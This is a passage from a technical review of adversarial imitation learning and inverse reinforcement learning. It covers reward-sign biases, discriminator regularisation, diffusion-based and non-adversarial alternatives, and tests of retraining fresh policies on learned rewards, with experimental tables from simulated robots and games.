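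FAIRL also did badly in practice. It performed so much worse than the others in Orsini and colleagues' first round of experiments that they left it out of the main round. They suspected that the exponential in its reward was the cause, because it can produce enormous values, and limiting the size of the rewards helped. Chirra and colleagues found that FAIRL performed poorly on both simulated robots and small video games.

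### Paid to stay, or paid to leave

The sign of the reward matters when the learner can influence how long an episode lasts. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the return of a trip of $T$ steps by

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

Adding a constant to the reward at each step makes no difference if all trips have the same length, because every policy's total reward changes by the same amount. If some trips are shorter, a positive constant favours long trips and a negative one favours short trips.

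Suppose the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it doesn't distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and $\gamma=0.99$. Under GAIL's reward, a taxi that reaches its destination in 10 steps gets a return of about 6.6, while one that circles the block forever gets 69. This preference for long episodes is called *survival bias*. If the reward is log D instead, the return is −6.6 for arriving and −69 for circling, but only −0.69 for ending the episode at the first step by driving into a wall. This preference for short episodes is called *termination bias*.

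Survival bias can appear even if the discriminator recognises the expert's actions perfectly. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider a reward of $R$ for each expert action and 0 for any other. The expert finishes the task in $p$ steps. A learner could copy all but the last step, then alternate forever between a wrong action and an expert action that undoes it. From step $p$ onwards, measured from that step, finishing earns $R$ and looping earns

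$$0+\gamma R+0+\gamma^3R+\cdots=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}R.$$

Looping gives a higher return than finishing once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.618, and about 50 times the return at $\gamma=0.99$. If wrong actions earn $-R$ instead of 0, as with a reward like AIRL's logit, which can take either sign, the loop's return is $-R/(1+\gamma)$, which is always less than the return from finishing.

Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grid worlds, with three runs per setting. In two of them, an episode ends only when the learner succeeds. In the other three, an episode can also end in failure, for instance when the learner opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives success rates.

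| Reward | Reach the goal | Unlock a door | Open the red door | Open two doors in order | Avoid lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D, with $D$ fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Logit | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

GAIL's reward made the learner wander until time ran out. With $D$ fixed at 0.5, the reward contained no information from the demonstrations, yet the learner always reached the goal in the first task because that was the only way to end the per-step penalty, so a good score on that task is not evidence of imitation. The logit did best, although its lead over $\log D$ is modest given only three runs.

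DAC, by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues (2018), addresses the cause of the problem by making all episodes equally long. When an episode ends, the learner enters an extra *absorbing state* and stays there, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. The value of ending an episode then depends on that learned reward. Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state doesn't distinguish success from failure, which may explain DAC's low score on the red door. However, they tested their own on-policy version of DAC, not the original.

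Survival bias helps in many robot tasks. A simulated robot that falls over ends its episode, so a reward for staying alive teaches it to stay upright. On tasks with episodes of varying length, Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward did much better than the others when there was no absorbing state, but that adding one removed the advantage. They infer that much of the learning came from the bias rather than from imitating the expert. The same bias may have contributed to GAIL's successes in 2016, including those on Hopper, Walker, Ant and the humanoid.

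The logit is a neutral reward only if it is positive about as often as it is negative. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* that it usually isn't, because their discriminator recognises most simulated driving as simulated, which makes the average logit negative. A simulated vehicle's episode ends when it collides or leaves the road, so the reward encourages it to do either one to stop accumulating negative rewards.

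An earlier version of their method added 5 to every reward. The right amount depends on the discriminator, however, because a stronger one gives lower logits and leaves less reason to stay on the road. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore recompute the offset in every round $n$ as

$$c(n)=\tilde r_{\text{target}}-\tilde r_{\text{mean}}(n),$$

where $\tilde r_{\text{mean}}(n)$ is the average logit over the simulated driving in that round. If the average falls from −4 to −7 and the target is 9, the offset rises from 13 to 16.

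The fixed and adaptive offsets were compared on the same driving model, with seven runs each. On one dataset, the adaptive offset reduced vehicle collisions from 1.09% to 0.67% and left positional accuracy about the same. On another, collisions fell from 1.38% to 0.70%, but the average distance from the real vehicle's final position rose from 8.5 to 9.1 metres. Raising the target at first made the driving both safer and more accurate, but beyond some point accuracy got worse. The best target was 9 on one dataset and 33 on the other, so it still has to be tuned. The offset works because it adds knowledge from outside the demonstrations, that drivers should avoid crashing. It would do harm in a task where the expert finishes early.

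### A formula found by search

Chirra and colleagues automated the search for a better formula. They started with the four in the table above. In each of ten rounds, the search drew 20 random pairs of formulas and gave each pair, with its scores, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote a new formula as code. The search trained policies with each new formula and measured how far their behaviour was from the expert's, using the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. It kept the ten best formulas for the next round. Testing 200 candidates on a simplified Space Invaders took three hours.

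The winner, which they call Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL), is

$$r(\ell)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell)+1\big]=\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This reward formula gives an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, with values of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.75 at $D=0.2$, 0.5 and 0.8. On Space Invaders, it brought the learner 20% closer to the expert than GAIL's formula did and raised the return by 12.5%.

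The more telling test used tasks that were not part of the search. These were two other small video games and five simulated robots, with ten demonstrations each and 16 runs per method. Only the reward formula differed. On the games, DAIL beat all four older formulas, for example reaching 101% of expert performance on Breakout against 85% for GAIL. On the robots it had the highest average, but its median was slightly below AIRL's, and AIRL did better on Reacher. DAIL also beat GAIL on Space Invaders when a different reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy.

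Chirra and colleagues explain the result using the logits that occur during training. Most lie between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 for nearly random behaviour. At $\ell=-2$, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at $\ell=0$, while DAIL's is less than 1%. Between −1 and 0, GAIL's reward roughly doubles and DAIL's grows eightfold. DAIL therefore gives almost no reward for random behaviour and a clear incentive to improve where the learner spends most of its time. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with DAIL also became less random than GAIL's and ended close to a policy trained on the true reward.

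A further experiment supports this account. The two factors $\sigma(\ell)$ and $\sigma(2\ell)$ are also bounded S-curves, but they fall off less sharply on the left than their product. The product performed best, followed by $\sigma(2\ell)$ alone and then the flatter $\sigma(\ell)$ alone. So a bounded reward is not enough, though all three results come from the game that the search optimised for. A second search on that game found curves of similar shape, and a search on Breakout found DAIL's formula again, apart from a factor of 2.

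When the discriminator was regularised differently or not at all, DAIL beat GAIL in three of five cases and lost in the other two, including the one with no regulariser. Formulas derived from less common divergences did better on Reacher and Walker but scored about zero on the games, perhaps because the rewards they produce are often negative and an episode ends when the player dies. DAIL's formula also doesn't correspond to any known divergence, so there is no guarantee that the learner will end up matching the expert.

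### Limiting how sharply the reward changes

The commonest remedy for overfitting is to limit how quickly the discriminator's output can change. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant $k$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $kd$. A *gradient penalty* encourages this by adding

$$\lambda_{\text{GP}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla D(s,a)\|-k)^2\big]$$

to the discriminator's loss, usually at points between the expert's pairs and the learner's. *Spectral normalisation* pursues the same aim by rescaling the weights of each layer.

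Blondé and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on simulated robots with an off-policy version of GAIL. Without it, the learner earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and combining it with noise on the expert's labels helped considerably, but the results stayed far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, the learner came close to the expert, and the other techniques added little. The researchers concluded that the penalty was necessary and sufficient in their setting.

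The on-policy version, by contrast, reached peak performance without the penalty, and did so sooner than with it on Ant and HalfCheetah. The penalty still sped up learning on Hopper, Walker and the humanoid. This difference between the two versions fits the paper's account of how bootstrapping spreads peaks from the reward to the critic.

Orsini and colleagues found that even the off-policy version got excellent results on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant without the gradient penalty or any other regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on harder tasks, such as the humanoid and a five-fingered robot hand. Spectral normalisation worked best overall, but standard techniques not designed for adversarial training, such as dropout and weight decay, came close and matched the gradient penalty.

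The discriminator's learning rate helps reconcile the two studies. Blondé and colleagues used one basic configuration, while Orsini and colleagues varied dozens of settings together. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A discriminator that learns very slowly is apparently less likely to overfit. Blondé and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that dropout and weight decay also limit sharp changes, though less directly. On this reading, both studies support keeping the reward smooth but differ over whether this requires a gradient penalty.

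Using a slow discriminator departs from the theory of two-timescale updates, which relies on the reward updating fast enough to stay close to a best response. In practice, though, a discriminator that fits a small set of demonstrations too quickly overfits to them instead of learning what distinguishes the policy from the expert.

No regulariser works best in every setting. When Chirra and colleagues ran GAIL on three small video games, its average was lowest with spectral normalisation and highest with no regulariser. Regularisation may have been less useful there because they used an on-policy algorithm.

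The source of the demonstrations also matters. Most studies use recordings of trained policies because these are easy to produce, but Orsini and colleagues also had human recordings for two robot-hand tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail. With the human recordings, regularisation helped more, smaller discriminators worked better, and GAIL's reward did better than AIRL's. AIRL's reward had done better with recordings of trained policies and an absorbing state. The learner could not match the human data exactly, because people pause to think and the demonstrators could stop when they considered the task done, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded divergence works better when an exact match is impossible. Two tasks are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that rankings based on artificial experts may not hold for human ones.

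### Pulling the discriminator back towards one half

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, analysed the oscillations using control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system to a desired state. Here the desired state is a policy equal to the expert's and a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere. They show that GAIL with an entropy term does not stay in that state. The discriminator gives every action the same reward there, so only the entropy term acts on the policy, pushing it towards randomness.

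Removing the entropy term makes the desired state an equilibrium again. Ho and Ermon rarely used this term, so its effect on the equilibrium cannot explain instability in most of their experiments.

Luo and colleagues add correction terms for both players. In a simplified version where each trip lasts one step, they prove that training converges if it starts close enough to the desired state. The policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which are exactly what the learner is trying to find out. The practical algorithm therefore keeps only the discriminator's correction, which subtracts

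$$\frac{k}{2}\Big(D(s,a)-\frac12\Big)^2$$

from its objective. This version has no convergence guarantee, even for one-step trips. But near $D=\tfrac12$ the term is approximately $k\ell^2/32$, a quadratic penalty on the logit. A quadratic penalty on the reward also stopped the circling in the two-action example, which may be a better explanation of why the practical version works.

This seems to work. Luo and colleagues added the term to DAC and trained on five simulated robots, with four demonstrations and five runs each. Training converged five times faster than without it on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah, and the oscillations shrank by a factor of about ten on Ant and more than three on Walker. Towards the end of training, the learner's states were less than half as far from the expert's as without the term on all five robots. Adding the term to the original GAIL mainly made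 the results more consistent. On Ant, the average return rose from 2,087 to 2,411, close to the expert's 2,408, and the spread fell from 187 to 21. On the other four robots, GAIL was already within about 5% of the expert. The method worked with values of $k$ from 0.1 to 10, so it needs little tuning.

### Diffusion models as discriminators

Another way to prevent overfitting is to make the discriminator solve a harder problem than telling two classes apart. A *diffusion model*, the kind of network used in many image generators, learns to predict the noise added to a sample. It predicts well for samples like its training data and badly for others, so its error measures how much a sample differs from that data.

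*DiffAIL* (2023) builds the discriminator from this error to help it generalise beyond the logged pairs. *SD2AIL* (2025) adds synthetic demonstrations and defines $D$ as the average of $e^{-\text{error}}$ over several noise levels. An error of 0.1 at every level gives $D=0.90$ and a GAIL reward of 2.35, while an error of 1 gives $D=0.37$ and a reward of 0.46.

Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning (DRAIL, 2024) runs the model twice on each sample, once with the label "expert" and once with "learner". The logit is the error with the learner label minus the error with the expert label, so errors of 0.9 and 0.2 give a logit of 0.7 and a $D$ of 0.67. According to *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), which adapts the method to robots that walk and handle objects, DRAIL's reward is more robust than an ordinary discriminator's and overfits less to the demonstrations.

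*Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) trains its diffusion model on the learner's transitions as well as the expert's data. It warns that if the model is trained on the expert's data alone and then frozen, and its error is used as a fixed reward, the policy can find states that have a low error but look nothing like the expert's. Adding the learner's transitions corrects the reward as the learner finds such states. The reward therefore still changes during training, so a diffusion model can make the discriminator smoother but does not remove the game between policy and reward.

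### Doing without the adversary

Diwan and colleagues' method, NEAR, does freeze the reward. It adds noise of several strengths to the expert's transitions and learns a function that measures how close a transition is to the noisy data. Strong noise spreads the data out, so even a poor learner gets a reward that varies with its behaviour. The learner starts with the strongest noise and moves to weaker noise as it improves, or back again if it gets worse. The reward is fixed within each noise level, and NEAR avoids the problem of a discriminator that wins too easily because it doesn't use one. On humanoid tasks such as walking and martial arts, NEAR's results were comparable to AMP's on several measures. This is encouraging for stability, but it doesn't show that the adversary was limiting performance. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (2024) also replaces the discriminator with a regression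 on noisy data, which tends to be more stable to train.

Other methods change the mathematics of the game. IQ-Learn, by Divyansh Garg and colleagues (2021), runs the classical loop's calculation backwards. Instead of picking a reward and solving for $Q$, it picks $Q$ and reads off the reward that would produce it,

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

which takes a single subtraction. The best policy for that reward, $e^{Q-V}$, comes for free. The game's objective then depends on $Q$ alone, apart from a penalty on the reward:

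$$\max_Q\;\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)-\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

One network therefore does the work of both players, and nothing is left to oscillate against it.

ValueDICE, by Kostrikov and colleagues (2020), uses a similar substitution so that the learner's average reward reduces to a quantity computed at the starting states. The algorithm can then learn from a fixed log without collecting new trips. It still maximises over one network and minimises over another, so it is still a game of sorts, although many papers class it as non-adversarial. Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting (ASAF), by Paul Barde and colleagues (2020), keeps the discriminator but removes reinforcement learning. It builds the discriminator from the probabilities of two policies, the learner's current one and a trainable one. The discriminator is best when the trainable policy equals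 the expert's, so after training the discriminator, the algorithm uses that policy as the learner's next one.

Removing a player has not reliably produced better imitation. Chirra and colleagues compared DAIL with behavioural cloning and the official implementation of IQ-Learn on four simulated robots, with four runs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 1, the average scores were:

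| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| IQ-Learn | −0.32 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| DAIL | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.97 |

IQ-Learn did no better than random actions on any of the robots. Scores this low from an established method may mean that its settings did not suit these demonstrations, and the inventors of the competing method ran the comparison. But Chirra and colleagues cite two independent studies from 2024 in which IQ-Learn also did worse than cloning, and they describe the record of ValueDICE and IQ-Learn as mixed, with adversarial methods often as good or better. IQ-Learn has no adversary, but its critic still learns by bootstrapping, which is one of the main sources of instability in the methods it was meant to replace.

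## Why is the final discriminator often a poor reward?

A training run can go smoothly and produce a good imitator, yet end with a reward that cannot train another one. *Retraining* tests for this by freezing the final reward, discarding the policy and training a new one from scratch. The classical loop in effect runs this test in every round, but adversarial imitation does not, and its final rewards often fail it.

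### A perfect match leaves nothing to rank

When the learner matches the expert exactly, GAIL's discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so every action earns the same reward of 0.69. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that any discriminator must likewise end up giving a constant score if that score is the only thing that trains the generator. Suppose the generated images already match the real ones, but the discriminator still scores some images higher than others. Training leaves the discriminator unchanged, because both sources supply the same mixture of images. But the generator can raise its score by producing more of the high-scoring images, which destroys the match. The match can therefore last only if every image gets the same score.

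A second influence on the generator can balance the scores. Written in rewards, the game that Dai and colleagues propose is

$$\max_r\;\min_p\;\sum_x\big(p_E(x)-p(x)\big)\,r(x)+K(p),$$

where $p_E$ is the expert's distribution (in their setting, that of the real images), $p$ is the learner's, and $K$ is a convex function. At the optimum the two distributions are equal, and wherever $p_E(x)$ is above zero the reward is

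$$r(x)=\frac{\partial K}{\partial p(x)}\Big|_{p=p_E}+\text{constant}.$$

The choice of $K$ thus determines what the final reward retains. In the example with one state and two actions, where the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.8, it makes this difference:

| $K(p)$ | Final reward, up to a constant | Action 1 minus action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Flat | 0 |
| $-\lambda H(p)$, the entropy term | $\lambda\log p_E$ | $\lambda\ln 4$ |
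| $\tfrac12\sum_x p(x)^2$ | $p_E$ | 0.6 |

With a constant $K$, the reward can be lower for things the expert never does, but nothing in the theory requires it to be.

Dai and colleagues tested this on sets of points in the plane whose true densities they knew. All four versions of the method generated good samples, but the discriminator was flat across the data when trained without an entropy term. Adding the term let it recover the shape of the density, except with one way of approximating the entropy. On data with 90% of the points in one cluster and 10% in another, that approximation led the discriminator to rank the smaller cluster higher, even though the generated samples were good.

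Adding an entropy term to GAIL can make the final discriminator a usable reward, but only because the policy then imitates the expert slightly less accurately. The entropy term does not appear in the discriminator's loss, so the ideal discriminator's output still depends only on the ratio of the policy's and expert's densities. It can rank actions only if those densities differ. In the two-action example, GAIL with an entropy weight of 0.1 settles at $x\approx0.76$ instead of 0.8, and its reward is about 0.115 higher for action 1. Retraining on this reward with the same entropy weight also gives 0.76. AIRL avoids this error because $f$ still ranks the actions when the discriminator outputs one half.

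### Stopping partway round the circle

Training usually stops before it reaches an equilibrium, so the final reward is rarely flat, but it may be worse than a flat one. In the earlier two-action run without an entropy term, the policy passed $x=0.8$ twice on every lap of the circle, once with $w=0.1$ and once with $w=-0.1$, where $w$ is the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2. Stopping the run at the second of these moments would give a policy that imitates the expert perfectly and a reward that favours the action the expert usually avoids.

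The table shows what a fresh policy learns from four possible final rewards. In every row, the original policy picks action 1 with probability 0.8, as the expert does.

| Final reward | How it arises | Retraining on return alone | Retraining with entropy weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | Equilibrium without entropy | Any $x$ | $x=0.5$ |
| $w=0.1$ | Circling, $x$ rising | $x=1$ | $x=0.73$ |
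| $w=-0.1$ | Circling, $x$ falling | $x=0$ | $x=0.27$ |
| $w=0.1\ln4\approx0.139$ | Equilibrium with entropy weight 0.1 | $x=1$ | $x=0.8$ |

Testing the original policy would not distinguish between these cases. Retraining reproduces the expert only with the last reward and the same entropy weight as the original run. A retrained policy that always picks action 1 does better than the expert if the expert picks action 2 by mistake, but it loses part of the expert's behavior if the expert mixes the actions deliberately.

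### Signals that the reward no longer gives

Fu and colleagues acknowledge a different problem in an appendix to the AIRL paper. They write that rewards often explain behaviour only near the current policy, because "the reward can 'forget' the signal that it gave to an ...". They kept 20 rounds of past behaviour to reduce this effect, but do not claim to have removed it.

Suppose a taxi can also turn right at a junction, into a canal, which the expert never does. Early in training, the learner often turns right, and the discriminator learns to give that turn a low reward. Once the learner stops turning right, the turn appears in neither the expert's log nor the learner's new trips, so the discriminator's loss no longer depends on the reward it gives that turn.

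A neural network uses the same weights for many inputs, so later updates can shift its output for the right turn, whereas a discriminator that stored a separate number for every action would keep the low value. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, also tends to pull the logit towards zero, which is the logit the expert's actions get when the policy matches the expert perfectly. A new policy that starts at random will turn right about a third of the time. If the frozen reward for the right turn has drifted even slightly above the reward for the other exits, the new policy learns to drive into the canal.

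During the original training, such a drift would correct itself once the learner started turning right again. Freezing the reward removes this correction.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, distinguish classical from adversarial methods by which player responds to the other. In the classical loop, the policy is a best response to the reward, so retraining on the final reward should give the same policy. In GAIL, the reward is a best response to the policy, so it is fitted only to that policy. With an entropy term, the two descriptions agree at an exact saddle point, but training rarely ends at one.

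Freezing the discriminator earlier doesn't solve the problem either. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that once the learner has changed, a discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can reward cues that no longer separate the learner from the demonstrations.

Some researchers regard a changing reward as an advantage. *RILe* (Albaba, Christen and colleagues, 2024) trains a second agent, the trainer, to supply the learner's rewards. The discriminator scores the learner's behaviour, and the trainer uses reinforcement learning to find rewards that lead to high scores. This is meant to guide the learner differently at different stages of training, and the paper reports better imitation than GAIL and AIRL on high-dimensional tasks. Changing the reward helps the policy during training, but a reward adapted to an advanced learner may work badly for a policy that is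 just starting to learn.

### States that neither player visits

A fresh policy also reaches states that appear in neither the log nor any earlier learner's trips, so the discriminator has to extrapolate there. Even if its errors average out to zero, reinforcement learning steers the policy toward state-action pairs whose reward is too high. Among 1,000 unfamiliar pairs whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error will typically be about 3.2. That can be enough for the pair to earn a higher reward than anything the expert does.

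A reward learned without an adversary can also have this problem. In *SR-Reward*, Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025) learn a reward from a fixed log, independently of any policy. The reward estimates how often the expert visits each state-action pair, so pairs the expert visits often should receive more. To check this, they added noise to expert trajectories for a simulated robot hand. The noisy versions received almost the same total reward as the originals, and the total fell only modestly even under strong noise.

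To address this, Azad and colleagues created slightly altered copies of the expert's states and actions and trained the reward to fall with distance from the originals. Noisy trajectories then scored much lower. But this works only close to the demonstrations. They consider the reward better suited to learning from a fixed dataset than to free exploration, where a learner might find distant states that the reward scores too highly. Retraining from scratch usually involves that kind of exploration.

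An adversarial discriminator has one advantage here because its negative examples include real mistakes as well as small alterations. How much this helps depends on which policies made the mistakes. Examples from only the last few policies may include few of the mistakes that a beginner makes.

### Features that have nothing to do with the task

A discriminator can also tell the expert and the learner apart by something irrelevant. Suppose the expert's recordings all come from dry days, with the windscreen wipers off, while the learner practises in the rain with the wipers on. Early in training, the learner takes the expert's route on 20% of trips, and a classifier that uses only the route is right 90% of the time. Once the learner takes the expert's route on 95% of trips, that classifier is right only 52.5% of the time, while a classifier that uses the wipers is still right every time.

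*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) found that GAIL's discriminators come to rely on features irrelevant to the task, which harms performance. At first, the discriminator can use either relevant or irrelevant features to distinguish the learner from the expert. As the learner improves, the relevant features stop separating the two, so the discriminator relies increasingly on the irrelevant ones. The risk is greatest with camera images and short logs, because many details of an image can differ by accident. The paper's method constrains the discriminator to use patterns relevant to the task.

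Better imitation can therefore make the reward worse. A new taxi trained on the final reward would learn to switch off its wipers but not where to go. Keeping old trips in the discriminator's training data would make the route informative again, because early learners often strayed from it. But the discriminator could still rely on the wipers alone, since they would still perfectly separate the expert's trips from the learners'.

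*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that such features can also mislead the original learner, whose behaviour may settle in meaningless states. It proposes a regulariser that favours features causally linked to the expert.

### A retraining test on simulated robots

Sapora and colleagues tested whether a learned reward could train new policies. Their baseline was GAIL with PPO, a gradient penalty and a discriminator that took only states as input, trained on 100 expert trajectories per robot. After training, they froze the reward and trained five new policies on it in the same environment. On Ant, the new policies had a negative return under the true reward. On Hopper, Walker and a humanoid, they stopped improving before they reached the expert's level. Sapora and colleagues suspect that these policies were stuck in local optima and would not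 have improved with more training.

They then made three main changes, which together they call IRL++. Each one exposes the reward to a wider range of behaviour.

One remedy is to train the discriminator on a buffer of trajectories from every past policy, so that it still penalizes mistakes that the learner has stopped making.

The method also trains five policies and five discriminators at the same time, with each discriminator learning from a different policy. The reward is the average of all five discriminators' outputs. If one discriminator scores an unfamiliar state too highly, the other four may not, which would reduce the error in the average.

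Finally, they sometimes reset a policy to random weights and let it learn again. Each reset brings back the mistakes of an untrained policy while the discriminator can still learn from them. Resets are frequent early in training and become rarer, so in effect training starts out closer to the classical loop and ends up closer to GAIL.

With these changes, fresh policies did much better on all the robots, though Walker and Ant still needed a lot of practice. To find out which changes mattered, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned reward and the true one in states the learner visited:

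| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Baseline with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Baseline with the buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Baseline with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All changes except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| All changes except the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All changes | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Resets made the largest difference, and with five policies, adding them alone achieved most of the gain. A larger network did not help, so the baseline's problem was probably not that its network was too small to represent the reward.

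These results fit the view that lost signals and unfamiliar states are major causes of failed retraining. They do not rule out flatness as a cause, because each reset also makes the learner easy to distinguish from the expert again. Correlation with the true reward is also an imperfect measure, because potential-based shaping can lower it without changing the optimal policy, and because it was measured only on states the learner visited, not those that a fresh policy might reach.

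### Shaping the reward by evolution

Because potential-based shaping leaves the game's payoff unchanged, even a reward that leads to the right policy can be slow to learn from. Sapora and colleagues therefore add a shaping term $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ after IRL++ has finished, and call the combined method EvIL. They find $\Phi$ with an *evolution strategy*, which improves a set of numbers by trying random variations:

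1. Make 64 randomly altered copies of the network $\Phi$.
2. For each copy, train a fresh policy on the learned reward plus the shaping term.
3. Score the copy by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves sooner.
4. Move $\Phi$ towards the alterations that scored well, and repeat for 300 generations.

This adds up to 19,200 training runs. On Hopper and Walker, each run covered only the first 20% of normal training, which is still equivalent to 3,840 full runs in total. Sapora and colleagues accept that nobody would do this on a physical robot to reduce the practice it needs. The method makes sense if practice is easy to get in a simulator and the final retraining happens somewhere it is harder to get.

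The shaping term sped up retraining on all four robots. On Hopper and the humanoid, the new policies matched or exceeded the expert, and on Ant they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the baseline reward. Using the expert's value estimates as $\Phi$ instead helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three, perhaps because those estimates are accurate only in states the expert visits, while a policy early in training spends most of its time in other states.

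The researchers also retrained policies in altered environments. In one test, a random action replaced the policy's choice 5% of the time. In the other, the robots had different limb lengths and joint ranges. EvIL did better than IRL++ without shaping, which did better than behavioural cloning. In the test with random actions, shaping improved final performance as well as retraining speed. Since shaping does not change which policy is optimal, the unshaped runs had presumably not found the best policy for their reward.

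### Keeping the reward separate from the discriminator

Ni and colleagues argue that a method can take small steps and still produce a *stationary* reward, one that leads a fresh policy to the expert's behaviour. Their method, f-IRL, trains a reward network alongside the discriminator. The discriminator estimates the density ratio $D/(1-D)$ in each state, and this estimate determines how the reward should change. For one choice of divergence, the update is

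$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\mathrm{cov}_{\tau}\Big(\sum_t\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s_t)}{\rho_\pi(s_t)},\;\sum_t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big),$$

where $\theta$ are the reward's parameters, $\rho$ counts visits to states alone, and the covariance is taken over the learner's trajectories $\tau$. Trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the learner get a higher reward.

Suppose each action in the two-action example leads to its own state. The covariance then equals $0.8-x$, the correction used in the classical loop. At a perfect match, the discriminator outputs one half and the update is zero, but the reward retains the accumulated changes. With entropy weight $\lambda$, the reward for action 1 is still $\lambda\ln4$ higher than the reward for action 2.

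On the simulated robots, f-IRL trained the policy for ten episodes after each reward update, starting from the previous policy. This keeps the policy close to a best response to the reward, whereas the theory of GAIL keeps the reward close to a best response to the policy. Ni and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on the final rewards, each of which had been learned from a single expert trajectory. The table gives the new policies' returns as a share of the expert's.

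| Reward from | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | – | – | −0.03 | – |

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning used the same warm-started policy updates here and did about as well as f-IRL, so the f-IRL formula was not essential. The AIRL result is harder to interpret because its reward came from a failed run. Even after extensive tuning, Ni and colleagues' implementation of AIRL barely imitated the expert on any of these robots. They did not retrain on GAIL's reward, which they consider unsuitable in principle.

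On the ant with two disabled legs, a policy retrained on the f-IRL reward scored 141. That is slightly more than Fu and colleagues reported for AIRL, but less than half the score of a policy trained on the true reward.

### Maximum likelihood with small steps

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use no discriminator at all. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Each round of their algorithm, ML-IRL, works as follows:

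1. Estimate the current policy's action values $Q$ under the current reward, including entropy.
2. Make the new policy proportional to $e^{Q}$.
3. Sample one expert trajectory and one from the learner, and change the reward's parameters to raise the expert's total reward relative to the learner's.

The exact gradient requires the best policy for the current reward, and step 2 only approximates that policy. To keep the error small, the policy has to improve faster than the reward changes. Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a stationary point is also a global optimum. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* extends guarantees for single-loop training to neural-network rewards if the networks are wide enough.

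Zeng and colleagues report that, in altered environments, their rewards train better policies than rewards from other methods do. They also argue that IQ-Learn's reward may not work in a new environment, because the method's estimate of $Q$ depends on the original environment's dynamics and only approximately satisfies the equation linking $Q$ to the reward.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, limit how much the reward can change in each round. They prove that if the change is small enough, the expert's actions never become less probable under the learned policy. The proof assumes that the algorithm solves for the best policy every time, as the nested loop does. It also uses a constant that grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 100 million at $\gamma=0.99$, so the limit would allow only tiny changes. Their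 practical algorithm, PIRO, therefore adjusts the limit as it runs and only partly trains the policy between reward updates.

They compared the methods on five robots with one expert trajectory each. These are the average scores of the policies trained alongside the rewards:

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Walker | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 997 | 508 | 4,158 | 3,536 | 1,299 |
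| AIRL | 991 | 281 | 73 | 14 | 2,251 |
| f-IRL | 980 | 470 | 244 | 362 | −1 |
| ML-IRL | 5,383 | 5,573 | 4,795 | 3,316 | 11,873 |
| PIRO | 5,967 | 5,955 | 5,644 | 3,362 | 12,587 |
| Expert | 5,926 | 5,501 | 5,525 | 3,633 | 12,266 |

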